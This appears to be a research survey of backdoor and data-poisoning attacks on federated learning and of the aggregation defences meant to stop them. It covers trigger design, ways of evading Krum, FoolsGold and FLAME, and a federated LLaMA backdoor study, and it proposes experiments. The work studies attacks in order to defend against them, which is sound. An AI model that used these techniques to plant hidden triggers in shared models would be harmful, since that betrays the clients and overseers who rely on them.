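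$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)}\left[\tilde L_a(\omega,\, \psi_a + \epsilon)\right]$$

The encoder therefore has to map triggered images to features that many similar heads assign to the target class. In the two-feature example, this pushes triggered images away from (1, −1) and towards (1, 1). Ye and colleagues also tried completely random heads, but these made the attack slow and unstable.

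BapFL reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.2% on MNIST, 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. Honest clients in FedPer train the encoder and head together on clean labelled data, but this did not remove the backdoor. Of six defences, including Simple-Tuning, only Multi-Krum was effective. It averages only the updates closest to one another. When Ye and colleagues adapted the attack to Multi-Krum, ASR still reached 70.6%.

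These results are consistent with those of Qin and colleagues, whose attacker could change only its data. They show that private heads are not a reliable defence under the usual threat model, in which the attacker fully controls its client. *BDPFL* (2025) therefore adds a defence to personalised federated learning. Each client trains a local model alongside the shared one, and the two learn from each other layer by layer to weaken any backdoor in the shared model.

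### When clients share the head and freeze the encoder

*Let's Focus* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2024) studies the opposite arrangement, federated transfer learning. The server trains an encoder on public labelled data and freezes it, and the clients then train a shared classification head on their private labelled data. All clients have the same objective. The attacker can't train the encoder to detect a new trigger, so the trigger must be made of features the encoder already extracts.

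To build this trigger, the attacker uses GradCam to find the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's prediction. The attacker fills those parts with random pixels, then adjusts the pixels to make the triggered image, when given the target label, produce gradients that point in the same direction as those from a real image of the target class. The trigger therefore covers the main object in the image with features of the target class.

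Three of the ten clients were malicious in the main tests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. KDk is a defence, and A3FL is an earlier attack that optimises its trigger but doesn't use GradCam to choose where to place it.

| Dataset | Three fixed triggers | A3FL | Focused trigger | Focused trigger with KDk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3–19.3 | 31.2 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
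| CINIC-10 | 11.6–13.5 | 24.3 | 73.3 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 7.8–9.7 | 10.0 | 72.1 | 32.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 4.1–5.4 | 10.1 | 86.5 | 82.2 |

The focused trigger averaged an ASR of 81% without a defence and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on each dataset. The attack depended on the trigger's placement. When the attacker optimised the trigger in the same way but put it in a corner, ASR was between 7.8% and 32.3%. Also covering the main object with noise raised this to between 23.4% and 40.0%.

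It is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from a backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 60% on every dataset when only one of 100 clients was malicious. A patch that covers the main object with features of another class might fool even an unpoisoned classifier. The main results omit the success rate for the model without an attack, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the trigger alone and how much the malicious clients add. Arazzi and Nocera also report results for the trigger size that worked best on each dataset, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger.

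This could also explain why most defences had little effect. Krum, trimmed mean, FLAME and FoolsGold try to limit the influence of suspicious client updates, but a trigger that relies mostly on the frozen encoder gives them little to detect. On traffic signs, Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME lowered the attack success rate, though it stayed above 50% for larger triggers, while FoolsGold raised it on every dataset.

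KDk instead changes how the server trains the encoder. It replaces each label with a distribution over several similar classes, which makes the features of different classes less distinct. It was effective only on SVHN and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### Poisoning through pseudo-labels

A client can also influence the labels that other clients use. In *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied a federation in which the server had 10,000 labelled images and 100 clients had only unlabelled ones. Clients trained with cross-entropy on confident pseudo-labels, so this federation was not mixed in the strict sense.

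The attack makes the model misclassify specific target images chosen in advance. It uses no trigger, and Liu and colleagues say they don't study backdoors. The attacker adds slightly altered copies of images to its unlabelled data, so that the model gradually extends a label from examples it can already classify to a target image. Once the model confidently labels one altered copy, it trains on that label and becomes more likely to give the next copy the same label.

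Thirty compromised clients that poisoned 0.1% of their data had a success rate of 84% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. With 1% poisoned, the rates were 99% and 94%. When a single compromised client held all the poisoned images, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 58% with 0.1% poisoned and 70% with 1%. When clients held only two classes each, poisoning 0.1% gave a success rate of 86% on CIFAR-10.

Pseudo-labels could also help a backdoor spread, depending on the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a racing stripe and some honest clients have unlabelled photos of striped cars. A poisoned model would label those cars as birds, and the honest clients would then train on the attacker's label and strengthen the backdoor. This wouldn't happen if the trigger were an artificial patch, because honest clients have no images with one. It also wouldn't happen on a client that trains only with a contrastive loss, because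 that client never uses the model's predicted labels.

Liu and colleagues propose a two-stage defence. The server adds up each client's past updates and keeps only clients whose total points in nearly the same direction as the server's own. It then weights the remaining models by their accuracy on a labelled test set. The defence reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 12% when attackers poisoned 0.1% of the data. The similarity threshold needed separate tuning for each dataset. The defence also assumes that honest clients are training classifiers, so the server couldn't use its accuracy test on a self-supervised client that sends only an encoder.

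### Clients with different tasks

Attacks on federated multi-task learning come closer to objective heterogeneity, because clients use different kinds of loss on a shared encoder. AT2FL, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, was designed for this setting. The attacker poisons data on some clients in order to harm others. If $\hat D$ is the poisoned data and $w_t(\hat D)$ the model that target client $t$ ends up with after the whole federation trains, the attacker solves

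$$\max_{\hat D} \sum_{t \in \text{targets}} L_t\big(w_t(\hat D)\big)$$

AT2FL estimates how a small change to each poisoned input would affect the target clients' losses, then changes the inputs in the direction that raises those losses. It is designed to make the targets' models worse in general, so it is not a backdoor attack.

*Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025) tested a simplified version along with six other attacks. Three clients learned to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling. Three others learned to predict the coordinates of facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth. The clients shared an encoder and kept private heads. The system averaged the encoders within each group, then combined them across groups using a rule designed to limit conflict between their updates.

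One attribute client was malicious. The table shows relative changes after 15 rounds. F1 measures classification accuracy, and higher is better.

| Attack | Malicious client's F1 | Other attribute clients' F1 | Landmark clients' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | −76% | Less than 1% change | Within 3% |
| Reversed updates | −10.5% | −7.7% | Less than 0.5% change |
| Updates scaled by 5 | −45.4% | −12.2% | +4 to 6% |
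| Simplified AT2FL | −7.4% | About 2% change | Within 11% |

Wang's evidence that attacks by a single client barely cross between tasks is weaker than it looks. Scaled updates raised the landmark clients' loss by 4 to 6%. The loss rose by 5 to 7% in another test, where Wang assumed that the attacker controlled the aggregation step and enlarged the combined update. Wang describes the first effect as marginal and the second as an effect on the entire federation, although they are almost the same size. The landmark loss also changed by up to 14% under attacks that had little effect on the other attribute clients, so small effects may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

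Wang also tested only a mild form of AT2FL. The original settings made training fail, so Wang made very small changes to the inputs in only eight batches. As described, the malicious client then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. This is close to adversarial training, a standard way to make models more robust, and it doesn't directly optimise against the other clients.

None of these experiments measured whether a backdoor can cross between tasks. One attack added a pixelated patch to the malicious client's images, but it didn't assign a target label, and Wang measured general performance instead of attack success rate. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, so a small drop at other clients doesn't show that they are safe. A landmark client doesn't predict classes, so the attacker would need a different goal there, such as moving the predicted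 position of the mouth.

### Which designs would let a backdoor through?

In a mixed federation that averages only encoders, private heads would probably offer some protection against an attacker who merely relabels images. They would offer much less against one who trains the encoder to give triggered images the features of the target class. BapFL shows that such a backdoor can work despite supervised training by honest clients, and BADFSS shows the same for self-supervised training. A mixture of the two is unlikely to always remove the backdoor, but switching between losses might weaken it faster than either loss alone.

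An attacker wouldn't necessarily need labels from the federation, because it could label some images itself and use BapFL, or use reference images as self-supervised attacks do. Honest clients with labels would then receive the poisoned encoder, even if the attacker's client was supposed to be self-supervised.

Sharing the classifier head removes one of the main obstacles to a backdoor reaching clients that train under another objective. In FedFusion's second stage, unlabelled clients receive the whole classifier, including any link between the trigger and the target label. Twin-sight averages self-supervised networks separately from supervised ones, but unlabelled clients also use the supervised network, so a backdoor in it could still reach them.

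Freezing the encoder blocks ordinary patch triggers only if the encoder was clean before it was frozen. If the clients had trained it together by self-supervision, an attacker could have planted a backdoor during that stage, and freezing would then protect the backdoor from later training.

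## Does disagreement among honest clients hide a poisoned update or dilute it?

When honest clients hold uneven data, their scattered updates tend to dilute a backdoor if the server averages everything, but can hide it if the server tries to filter out suspicious updates. The experiments below varied the data while all clients minimised the same kind of loss, and no one appears to have varied the loss itself.

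Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, measured both effects on one attack, A3FL, which optimises its trigger during training. One of 100 clients was malicious, ten took part in each round, and all trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with labels. As the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ fell from 0.9 to 0.1, making the data more uneven across clients, A3FL's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.2% to 17.0% under plain averaging but rose from 11.2% to 70.6% under Krum. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. When honest updates scatter, Krum is more likely to select a malicious update, which is then applied without being averaged with honest ones.

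Disagreement among honest clients diluted the poisoned update more often than it hid it. The attack success rate (ASR) fell with ten of the 13 server rules in the comparison, although each figure comes from a single random seed.

### When uneven data weakens a backdoor

The first detailed study of this question was by Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*. They controlled unevenness by limiting each client to at most $c$ of the $C$ classes, and defined a heterogeneity index

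$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

The index is 0 when a client may hold every class and 1 when it holds only one. Half the clients in each round were malicious and put a trigger on half of their data. As the index rose, the median attack success rate fell sharply and results varied more between runs. Zawad and colleagues suggest that a client with few classes overfits to them, and that the strong local features it learns outweigh the trigger.

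But the malicious clients' own data also became more uneven, which could explain much of the drop. In a separate experiment, Zawad and colleagues left the honest clients unchanged and misled the attackers about the overall mix of classes, which the attackers tried to copy in their own data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 84% when the attackers copied the true mix and 18% when they copied a very different one. An attacker with unrepresentative data can therefore fail even if honest clients disagree no more than before.

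Strong attacks lose less effectiveness when data is split unevenly among clients. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, Yang, Yan and colleagues tested four attacks on even and uneven splits, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. BadNets, the standard attack, adds a patch to images and changes their labels. The LP attack poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. Their own attack shrinks each layer's update until it is no larger than the shared model's previous change in that layer. The table gives ASR (%) under plain averaging, with VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

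| Attack | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Layer-wise alignment | 96.9 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 96.7 |
| LP | 95.4 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| DBA (split trigger) | 54.9 | 34.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The layer-wise attack lost 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, about one standard deviation of its results on uneven data. LP lost 10.7 points on CIFAR-100, and DBA lost 21 on CIFAR-10. But with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, no attack's result changed by more than a point. An attack in *Bypassing Krum* (2026) was similarly stable under Krum, with an attack success rate of 99.9% at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 98.2% at $\alpha = 0.3$.

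Results for language models are similar. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on a LLaMA model that ten clients fine-tuned together. Under plain averaging, the mean ASR was 66.2% with an even split and 55.9% with an uneven one ($\alpha = 0.1$), which contradicts their statement that uneven data makes backdoors more effective. Most of this drop came from one attack, MTBA, which fell from 50.0% to 6.3%. The mean for the other four fell only from 70.2% to 68.2%. Mean ASR was 72.9% at $\alpha = 100$, which is almost an even split, so differences of several points may be noise.

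### Late poisoning and overfitted honest clients

Attackers can avoid some of the dilution by poisoning later in local training. Zawad and colleagues compared attackers that spread their poisoned examples over ten local batches with attackers that put the same number into the first, middle or last five. Poisoning the last five gave the highest attack success rate, probably because later clean batches make the model forget the trigger. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with a fifth as much poisoned data, which in one test was 0.2% of all training data. The advantage of late poisoning grew as the data became more uneven.

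This makes a backdoor stronger but doesn't hide it. The evidence that disagreement among honest clients can hide a poisoned update comes from the clients' last layers. Zawad and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each client's last layer and that of the previous shared model. As the heterogeneity index rose, the similarity of honest clients fell, sometimes below that of the malicious clients, because honest clients with few classes overfit. This makes it harder for a server to detect malicious clients by the low similarity that results from overfitting to the trigger.

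### CollaPois: attackers that agree with each other

If honest updates point in many directions, they partly cancel, and a small group that always pushes the same way can steer the average. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, built an attack called CollaPois on this idea. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored model $X$ on the data of all its clients. In each round, a malicious client that receives the shared model $\theta$ sends

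$$\psi\,(X - \theta), \qquad \psi \sim U[a, b]$$

where $\psi$ is a random number slightly below 1. Every malicious client therefore pulls the shared model towards the same point.

Lai and colleagues also estimated how many malicious clients this needs. They assume that all updates have the same maximum length and that, in the worst case, honest client $i$ resists with strength $\cos \beta_i$. An update at a right angle to the attackers' direction offers no resistance. The attackers win the round if

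$$\sum_{\text{malicious}} \psi_c \;\geq\; \sum_{\text{honest}} \cos \beta_i$$

Replacing $\cos \beta$ with $1 - \beta^2/2$ and averaging gives the share of malicious clients required:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|N|} \geq \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the angles in radians. With $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and no variation in the angles, the formula gives 42% at 45 degrees and 13% at 75 degrees. The 13% figure is too low because the approximation is poor for large angles; the cosine itself gives 21%. At 81 degrees the formula gives 0%, which would mean no attackers are needed, while the cosine gives 14%. With either calculation, fewer attackers are needed the closer honest updates are to right angles.

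The measured benefit to the attacker was small. With 1% of clients malicious, CollaPois's average ASR rose from 79.9% at $\alpha = 100$ to 83.3% at $\alpha = 0.01$. The trend reversed slightly under MetaFed, where clients learn from their neighbours' models. ASR also varied widely between clients. In one test on handwritten characters, it was 98.5% for the most affected 1% of honest clients and 31.6% for the least affected half. Clients whose mix of labels resembled the attackers' were more vulnerable.

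Lai and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between malicious and honest updates. They say the random multiplier scatters the malicious updates in both length and direction, but multiplying an update by a positive number changes only its length. Two malicious clients in the same round would therefore send exactly parallel updates, which a server could notice by comparing clients in pairs. In Chen and colleagues' language models, malicious updates did agree closely with each other, while honest ones scattered. Disagreement among honest clients may therefore hide a single attacker while making a coordinated group easier to detect.

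### SCAFFOLD: when honest clients carry the attack

SCAFFOLD's correction for client drift relies on stored gradient estimates called control variates. Client $i$ keeps its own, $c_i$, and the server keeps the average, $c$. If $g_i(w)$ is the client's current gradient and $\eta$ its step size, each local step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(g_i(w) - c_i + c\big)$$

*Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker can exploit this correction. The malicious client reports a control variate computed from its poisoned model, and the server averages this into $c$. If one of 20 clients shifts its variate by 20 units in some direction, $c$ shifts by 1, and every honest client then trains as if its gradient had changed by 1. The server updates $c$ only with changes from participating clients, so the attacker's last contribution can remain in $c$ after the attacker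 leaves.

The attacker also uses $c$ to predict where the shared model is going. If $w_p$ is its poisoned model, $w_g$ the shared model and $n$ the number of clients, its forecast for $j$ rounds ahead is

$$P_j = \frac{w_p + (n-1)\,w_g}{n} - \eta\, j\, c$$

The attacker trains the backdoor to work in both $w_p$ and $P_j$, with $j = 10$. It also trains a generative network to produce images of the classes missing from its uneven data. On CIFAR-10, this kept clean accuracy at about 55%, compared with less than 25% for a baseline attack without the extra images.

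The tests used 20 clients with labeled data, half of which took part in each round. Each client held data from only a few classes. The attacker was active from round 10 to round 40 of 100. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack's backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% to the end, while earlier attacks fell below 50% after round 60. Han and colleagues ran these comparisons under SCAFFOLD, so the results don't show how much of the durability comes from SCAFFOLD itself and how much from the forecast and the generated images.

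### DOPA: rehearsing the disagreement

DOPA's attacker prepares for varied clients by imitating them. It makes several copies of the shared model and trains each on a different part of its own data with a different learning rate. It then looks for one trigger $\delta$ that works on all the copies $f_k$:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_k\left[\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_k(x \oplus \delta),\, t\big)\right]$$

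At each step, the attacker computes a gradient for the trigger from every copy and takes a larger step the more these gradients agree. The tests used three copies and one malicious client, which took part in about five of the 50 rounds in the attack period.

DOPA's ASR under plain averaging was 100% at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where A3FL's had collapsed. At $\alpha = 0.1$, DOPA's ASR was also above 70% under 10 of the 12 defences. More variety among the copies did not always help. In a test with added noise as a defence, the backdoor lasted longer with five copies than with two or ten. Qin and colleagues suggest that with ten copies, conflicting gradients prevented the attacker from finding a good trigger.

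Some of DOPA's success doesn't come from poisoning. One of its triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.4% on a clean model, so it can work regardless of whether averaging hides or dilutes the poisoned update. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, and ASR still reached 40–50%. DOPA's ASRs under Krum, 42.8% and 46.9%, are in that range, so the trigger alone could account for them.

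### What carries over to different losses?

CollaPois exploits the partial cancellation of honest updates that point in different directions. The same cancellation should occur when clients train on different objectives, because it depends on the directions and lengths of the updates and not on why they differ. Suppose half the honest clients send updates of length 1 in one direction and half in another. Their average has length 0.71 if the directions are at right angles and 0.5 if they are 120 degrees apart, compared with 1 if all the clients agree. A shorter average counteracts the poisoned update less. But the attacker would find it harder to estimate the angles from its own data, since it would have to train under both losses.

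The SCAFFOLD attack would carry over most directly, because a self-supervised client would add $c$ to its encoder's steps whatever loss it minimises. A supervised attacker could therefore steer that client's training without using a similar loss.

Dilution is less certain to carry over to clients with different objectives. Zawad and colleagues' explanation relies on clients that lack some classes, but clients can have different losses even when they all have every class. Self-supervised encoders also seem less sensitive to class imbalance, as Shi and colleagues found with SimCLR, so they may overfit less and make a poisoned update harder to hide.

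DOPA varied the data and the learning rate but not the loss. Qin and colleagues justify this by showing that higher learning rates and more uneven data both increase the variance of updates. But a different loss can change the direction of a client's first step, whereas a higher learning rate changes only its length. The attacker could add a self-supervised copy of the model to its simulated training, but that copy would have no classification head, so the attacker couldn't use it to compute the cross-entropy of the target label.

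Different losses might also split honest updates into separate groups, whereas uneven data usually produces one wide spread. Suppose supervised clients send updates within 0.1 of (1, 0), and an equal number of self-supervised clients send updates within 0.1 of (0, 1). The overall average is near (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from each group's centre. A malicious update at (1, 0.3) is only 0.54 from the average, so a server that scores updates by this distance would rank it as less suspicious than any honest update. If the server compared it only with supervised clients, it would be 0.3 from their centre, at least three times as far as any honest member. Different objectives could therefore hide a poisoned update less well than uneven data does if the server knows which clients have labels.

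Honest clients dilute a poisoned update less in the head when some of them don't send one. If ten equally weighted clients share an encoder and only four, including the attacker, send a head, the attacker has 10% of the weight in the encoder's average but 25% in the head's. Missing heads also limit what we can conclude from Zawad and colleagues' similarity measurements, which used the last layer, because clients without labels may not send that layer.

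### An experiment that would isolate the objective

The missing experiment would keep the data, attackers and rounds the same and vary only the share of honest clients that train by self-supervision. For example, 20 honest clients and one attacker could each hold 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same mix of classes. All would take part in every round, start from the same encoder, and take the same number of steps with the same batch size. The number of honest clients using SimCLR would be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 across five sets of runs, and these clients would send only an encoder. The other honest clients would train an encoder and a head with cross-entropy.

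The attacker's loss must stay the same whatever the mix of honest clients' objectives. The loss that Wang and colleagues use in ADCA would work, because it compares encoder features and needs no head. The trigger should be a fixed patch, since an optimised one might fool even a clean model. After training, the researchers would measure attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy by linear evaluation, using the same held-out labelled images for every encoder. Each run would need a matching run without the attacker to show the trigger's baseline ASR.

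The same runs could measure dilution and hiding separately, without any active defence. To measure dilution, researchers would track the attack success rate under plain averaging, including after the attacker stops. To measure hiding, they would record how far the malicious update lies from the honest average, both across all clients and among those that send the same parts of the model.

Comparing the mixed runs with the runs at 0% and 100% matters more than comparing those two ends with each other, because clients disagree about the objective only in the mixed runs. If that disagreement dilutes backdoors, ASR should be lower in the mixed runs than at either end. A steady rise or fall from 0% to 100% would suggest that one loss is easier to attack than the other. The researchers should also measure the angle between the two groups' average updates to check that the losses pull the encoder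 in different directions.

Two other differences could distort the comparison. Contrastive updates may differ in length from supervised ones, which would change the attacker's relative influence. Repeating the runs with all honest updates scaled to a common length would control for this. The number of labels also falls as more clients switch to SimCLR. Another set of runs could leave those clients out while keeping the attacker's weight at one twenty-first, to separate the effect of adding self-supervised clients from that of losing labelled ones. Repeating all the runs at $\alpha = 0.1$ would show whether different losses and uneven data reinforce each other.

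## Do defences that compare client updates still work when honest clients disagree?

Defences that look for unusual client updates become less reliable when honest clients disagree. In one test, a defence called FoolsGold held a backdoor's attack success rate to 0.3% when data was split evenly across clients, but the same backdoor reached 70.4% on uneven data. Other defences kept backdoors out when data was uneven, but discarded a third or more of the honest clients. When attackers designed their updates to evade the defence, one or two malicious clients in twenty were often enough for the attack to succeed.

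In all of these tests, the honest clients trained on the same kind of supervised loss and differed only in their data. Simple arithmetic suggests that the same defences would have more trouble if clients also trained on different objectives.

### How five defences treat an update

Suppose $n$ clients send updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, and the server expects at most $f$ of them to be malicious.

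Krum looks for the update in the most crowded spot:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

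Trimmed mean treats each network weight separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that the clients propose for that weight, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. The coordinate median keeps only the middle value.

Norm clipping doesn't try to identify attackers. It shortens any update that is longer than a threshold $M$, which limits how far one client can move the model. In the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested, the server replaces each update with

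$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

In FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over past rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. It then lowers the weight of any client whose total points in nearly the same direction as another client's. The defence assumes that attackers with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data.

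FLAME combines three steps:

1. The server groups the updates by direction with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, and keeps only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients.
2. It shortens the remaining updates that are longer than the median length.
3. It averages them and adds random noise to blur whatever is left of a backdoor.

### Arithmetic with two honest groups

In a hypothetical example, five honest clients train for one objective and send the update (1, 0). Five other honest clients train for another objective and send (0, 1). One malicious client sends (0.7, 0.7).

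With $n = 11$ and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. The malicious update has a squared distance of 0.58 from every honest one, so its score is $8 \times 0.58 = 4.64$. An honest update has four identical neighbours at distance 0, the malicious one at 0.58 and three from the other group at 2 each, for a score of 6.58. Krum applies the malicious update because it has the lowest score. If all ten honest clients send (1, 0), they each score 0 and Krum rejects the malicious update.

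| Server rule | Result with two honest groups | Result with one honest group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.52, 0.52) | (0.97, 0.06) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (0.52, 0.52) | (1, 0) |
| Coordinate median | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0) |
| Krum | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0) |

The honest average in the first case is (0.5, 0.5), so plain averaging does better than Krum or the median. Trimmed mean drops only honest values, because the malicious ones lie in the middle.

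The other defences don't help either. The malicious update has a length of 0.99, so clipping at 1 doesn't change it. FoolsGold would penalise the honest clients, whose updates have exact duplicates, more than the attacker, whose update has a similarity of 0.71 to everyone else's. Neither honest group makes up more than half of the eleven clients, so FLAME has no obvious majority to keep. Real updates from clients with the same objective would differ from each other, which would make all of these results less extreme.

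Krum can also shut out honest clients in a mixed federation when there is no attacker. Suppose six clients send (1, 0) and four send (0, 1). With $f = 1$, updates from the larger group score 4 and those from the smaller group score 8. The server would apply an update from the larger group in every round, and the smaller group would never influence the encoder. If the six are self-supervised and the four have labels, the encoder would learn nothing from the labels.

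### Comparing clients only with their own kind

A server that knows each client's objective can group clients by objective and run Krum within each group. Suppose the malicious client claims to belong to the group at (1, 0). That group now has six members, so Krum scores each update against its three nearest neighbours. The honest members score 0 and the malicious one scores 1.74, so Krum rejects it. Averaging the updates Krum selects from the two groups gives (0.5, 0.5), the same as the average of the honest updates.

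Running Krum separately within small groups of clients reduces the number of attackers it can tolerate. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Krum's formal guarantee requires $n \geq 2f + 3$, where $n$ is the total number of clients in the group and $f$ is the number of attackers. The guarantee therefore holds for ten honest clients with up to seven attackers, but for five with only up to two, and for three it fails with even one. Attackers can choose to join the smallest group. Krum also keeps only one client's update per group, discarding most of the honest training in each round.

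The aircraft-engine study shows what happens in such small groups, although all its clients shared one objective. Four simulated operators trained a network to predict how long an engine will last and whether it is about to fail. Two operators had engines with one type of fault, and two had engines with two types. One malicious operator altered a temperature reading in 30% of its examples, as a trigger, and labelled those engines as healthy. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients when one is malicious, so it did not apply here. The table shows the percentage of failing engines that the model classified as healthy when the trigger was present.

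| Setting | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9 | 49.8 | 6.4 |
| Six clients, one malicious | 45.8 | 18.2 | 3.4 |
| Four clients, engines under six operating conditions | 99.9 | 92.6 | 16.1 |

Krum worked well here, but it made predictions worse even without an attack, raising the typical error in predicting an engine's remaining life from 16.6 flight cycles to 18.7. Krum keeps only one client's update, so when honest clients disagree, the result depends heavily on which client it picks. Under three attacks meant to damage the model, the error was about 19 cycles in four of five runs and about 41 in the fifth, where, according to Mitra and colleagues, Krum had picked an honest client whose model fitted poorly.

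The study also tested a design that mixed federations are likely to use, in which clients share an encoder but keep private heads. With no defence beyond the private heads, the attack success rate (ASR) on honest clients' models averaged 63.3%, and individual runs ranged from 14% to 100%. The rate was no higher on the attacker's own model. Running Krum on the shared encoders reduced the honest clients' average to 2.8%. The attacker used a fixed trigger and did not try to evade Krum, so the test favoured the defence.

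### How much disagreement can any rule tolerate?

Allouah and colleagues proved a general limit in 2023. They describe disagreement among the honest clients $H$ with two constants, $G$ and $B$, chosen so that for all weights $w$

$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 \;\leq\; G^2 + B^2\, \lVert \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2$$

where $L_H$ is the honest clients' average loss. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient.

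No server rule can guarantee a bounded error for every federation with given constants unless the malicious share of clients is below

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The share of malicious clients must stay below one half if $B = 0$, one third if $B = 1$ and one sixth if $B = 2$. Even then, no number of training rounds can guarantee an error below a floor that grows with $G^2$. This is because a malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, so the server can't tell them apart.

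The earlier two-client FedAvg example shows why a mixed federation can't avoid this floor. If honest clients are split evenly between the two losses, the average gradient at $w = 0.8$ is zero but the individual gradients are 0.8 and −0.8, so $G^2$ must be at least 0.64. Far from that point, each client's gradient differs from the average by about 0.6 times the size of the average, so $B^2$ must be more than 0.36. The guarantee therefore holds only when less than about 42% of clients are malicious.

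Like the constant $\kappa$ in the analysis of FedNova, $G$ can stay large in a mixed federation even if every client holds the same images. These are worst-case limits, so a defence may do better against a particular attack, but most defences fail well before reaching these limits.

### Tests on uneven data

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine published defences, none of them their own, on supervised classifiers. Of 100 clients, 25 took part in each round, and 30% were malicious. The attackers used DBA, a split-trigger attack, and did not adapt to the defences. A defence counted as successful if it kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

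FLAME, among the best defences, blocked the backdoor in most CIFAR-10 settings, including a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, but ASR reached 91.9% at $\alpha = 0.1$. In a finer sweep of $\alpha$, FLAME began to fail just below 0.4. FoolsGold failed whenever clients had different mixes of classes, with an ASR above 92%, but worked when clients differed only in the amount of data or in noise added to their images.

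FoolsGold failed even though varied honest clients should make a group of attackers stand out, because the malicious clients also held different classes. It compared the last layer of the network, which depends strongly on a client's labels, so the attackers no longer resembled one another.

Milder attacks were harder to detect. When each client held two classes, FoolsGold failed against attackers who poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded against those who poisoned 40%. In the same setting, FLAME failed against malicious clients that made one pass over their data but succeeded against those that made three or more. Ye and colleagues conclude that uneven data can affect an update more than the backdoor does.

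In the most extreme test, each honest client held a single class, and the attackers gave a wrong label to a set of unusual images. The honest clients therefore behaved much like the attackers, since each assigned one label to its own distinctive images. Only FoolsGold stopped the attack, because the attackers shared the same images and sent similar updates. FLDetector assumes that honest updates are easier to predict, and FLShield assumes that they perform better on clean data. Both ranked the malicious clients above the honest ones, because the attackers agreed with one another and the shared model had learned more from them than from the honest clients, who disagreed. Self-supervised clients could face a similar problem if a server judged them by how well their models classify images.

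Abacha, Teo and colleagues (*FedSurrogate*, 2026) ran the same attacks on even and uneven data, which makes the effect of disagreement easier to see. Four of 20 clients were malicious, and the uneven split used $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in per cent, with accuracy averaged over three attacks. Neurotoxin is an attack that changes only weights that honest clients rarely update. AlignIns is a defence that compares the directions and signs of updates.

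| Defence | ASR, full trigger, even | ASR, full trigger, uneven | ASR, Neurotoxin, even | ASR, Neurotoxin, uneven | Accuracy, even | Accuracy, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| FoolsGold | 0.3 | 70.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| AlignIns | 0.2 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 91.0 | 87.6 |
| FLAME | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 88.6 | 83.3 |
| FedSurrogate | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

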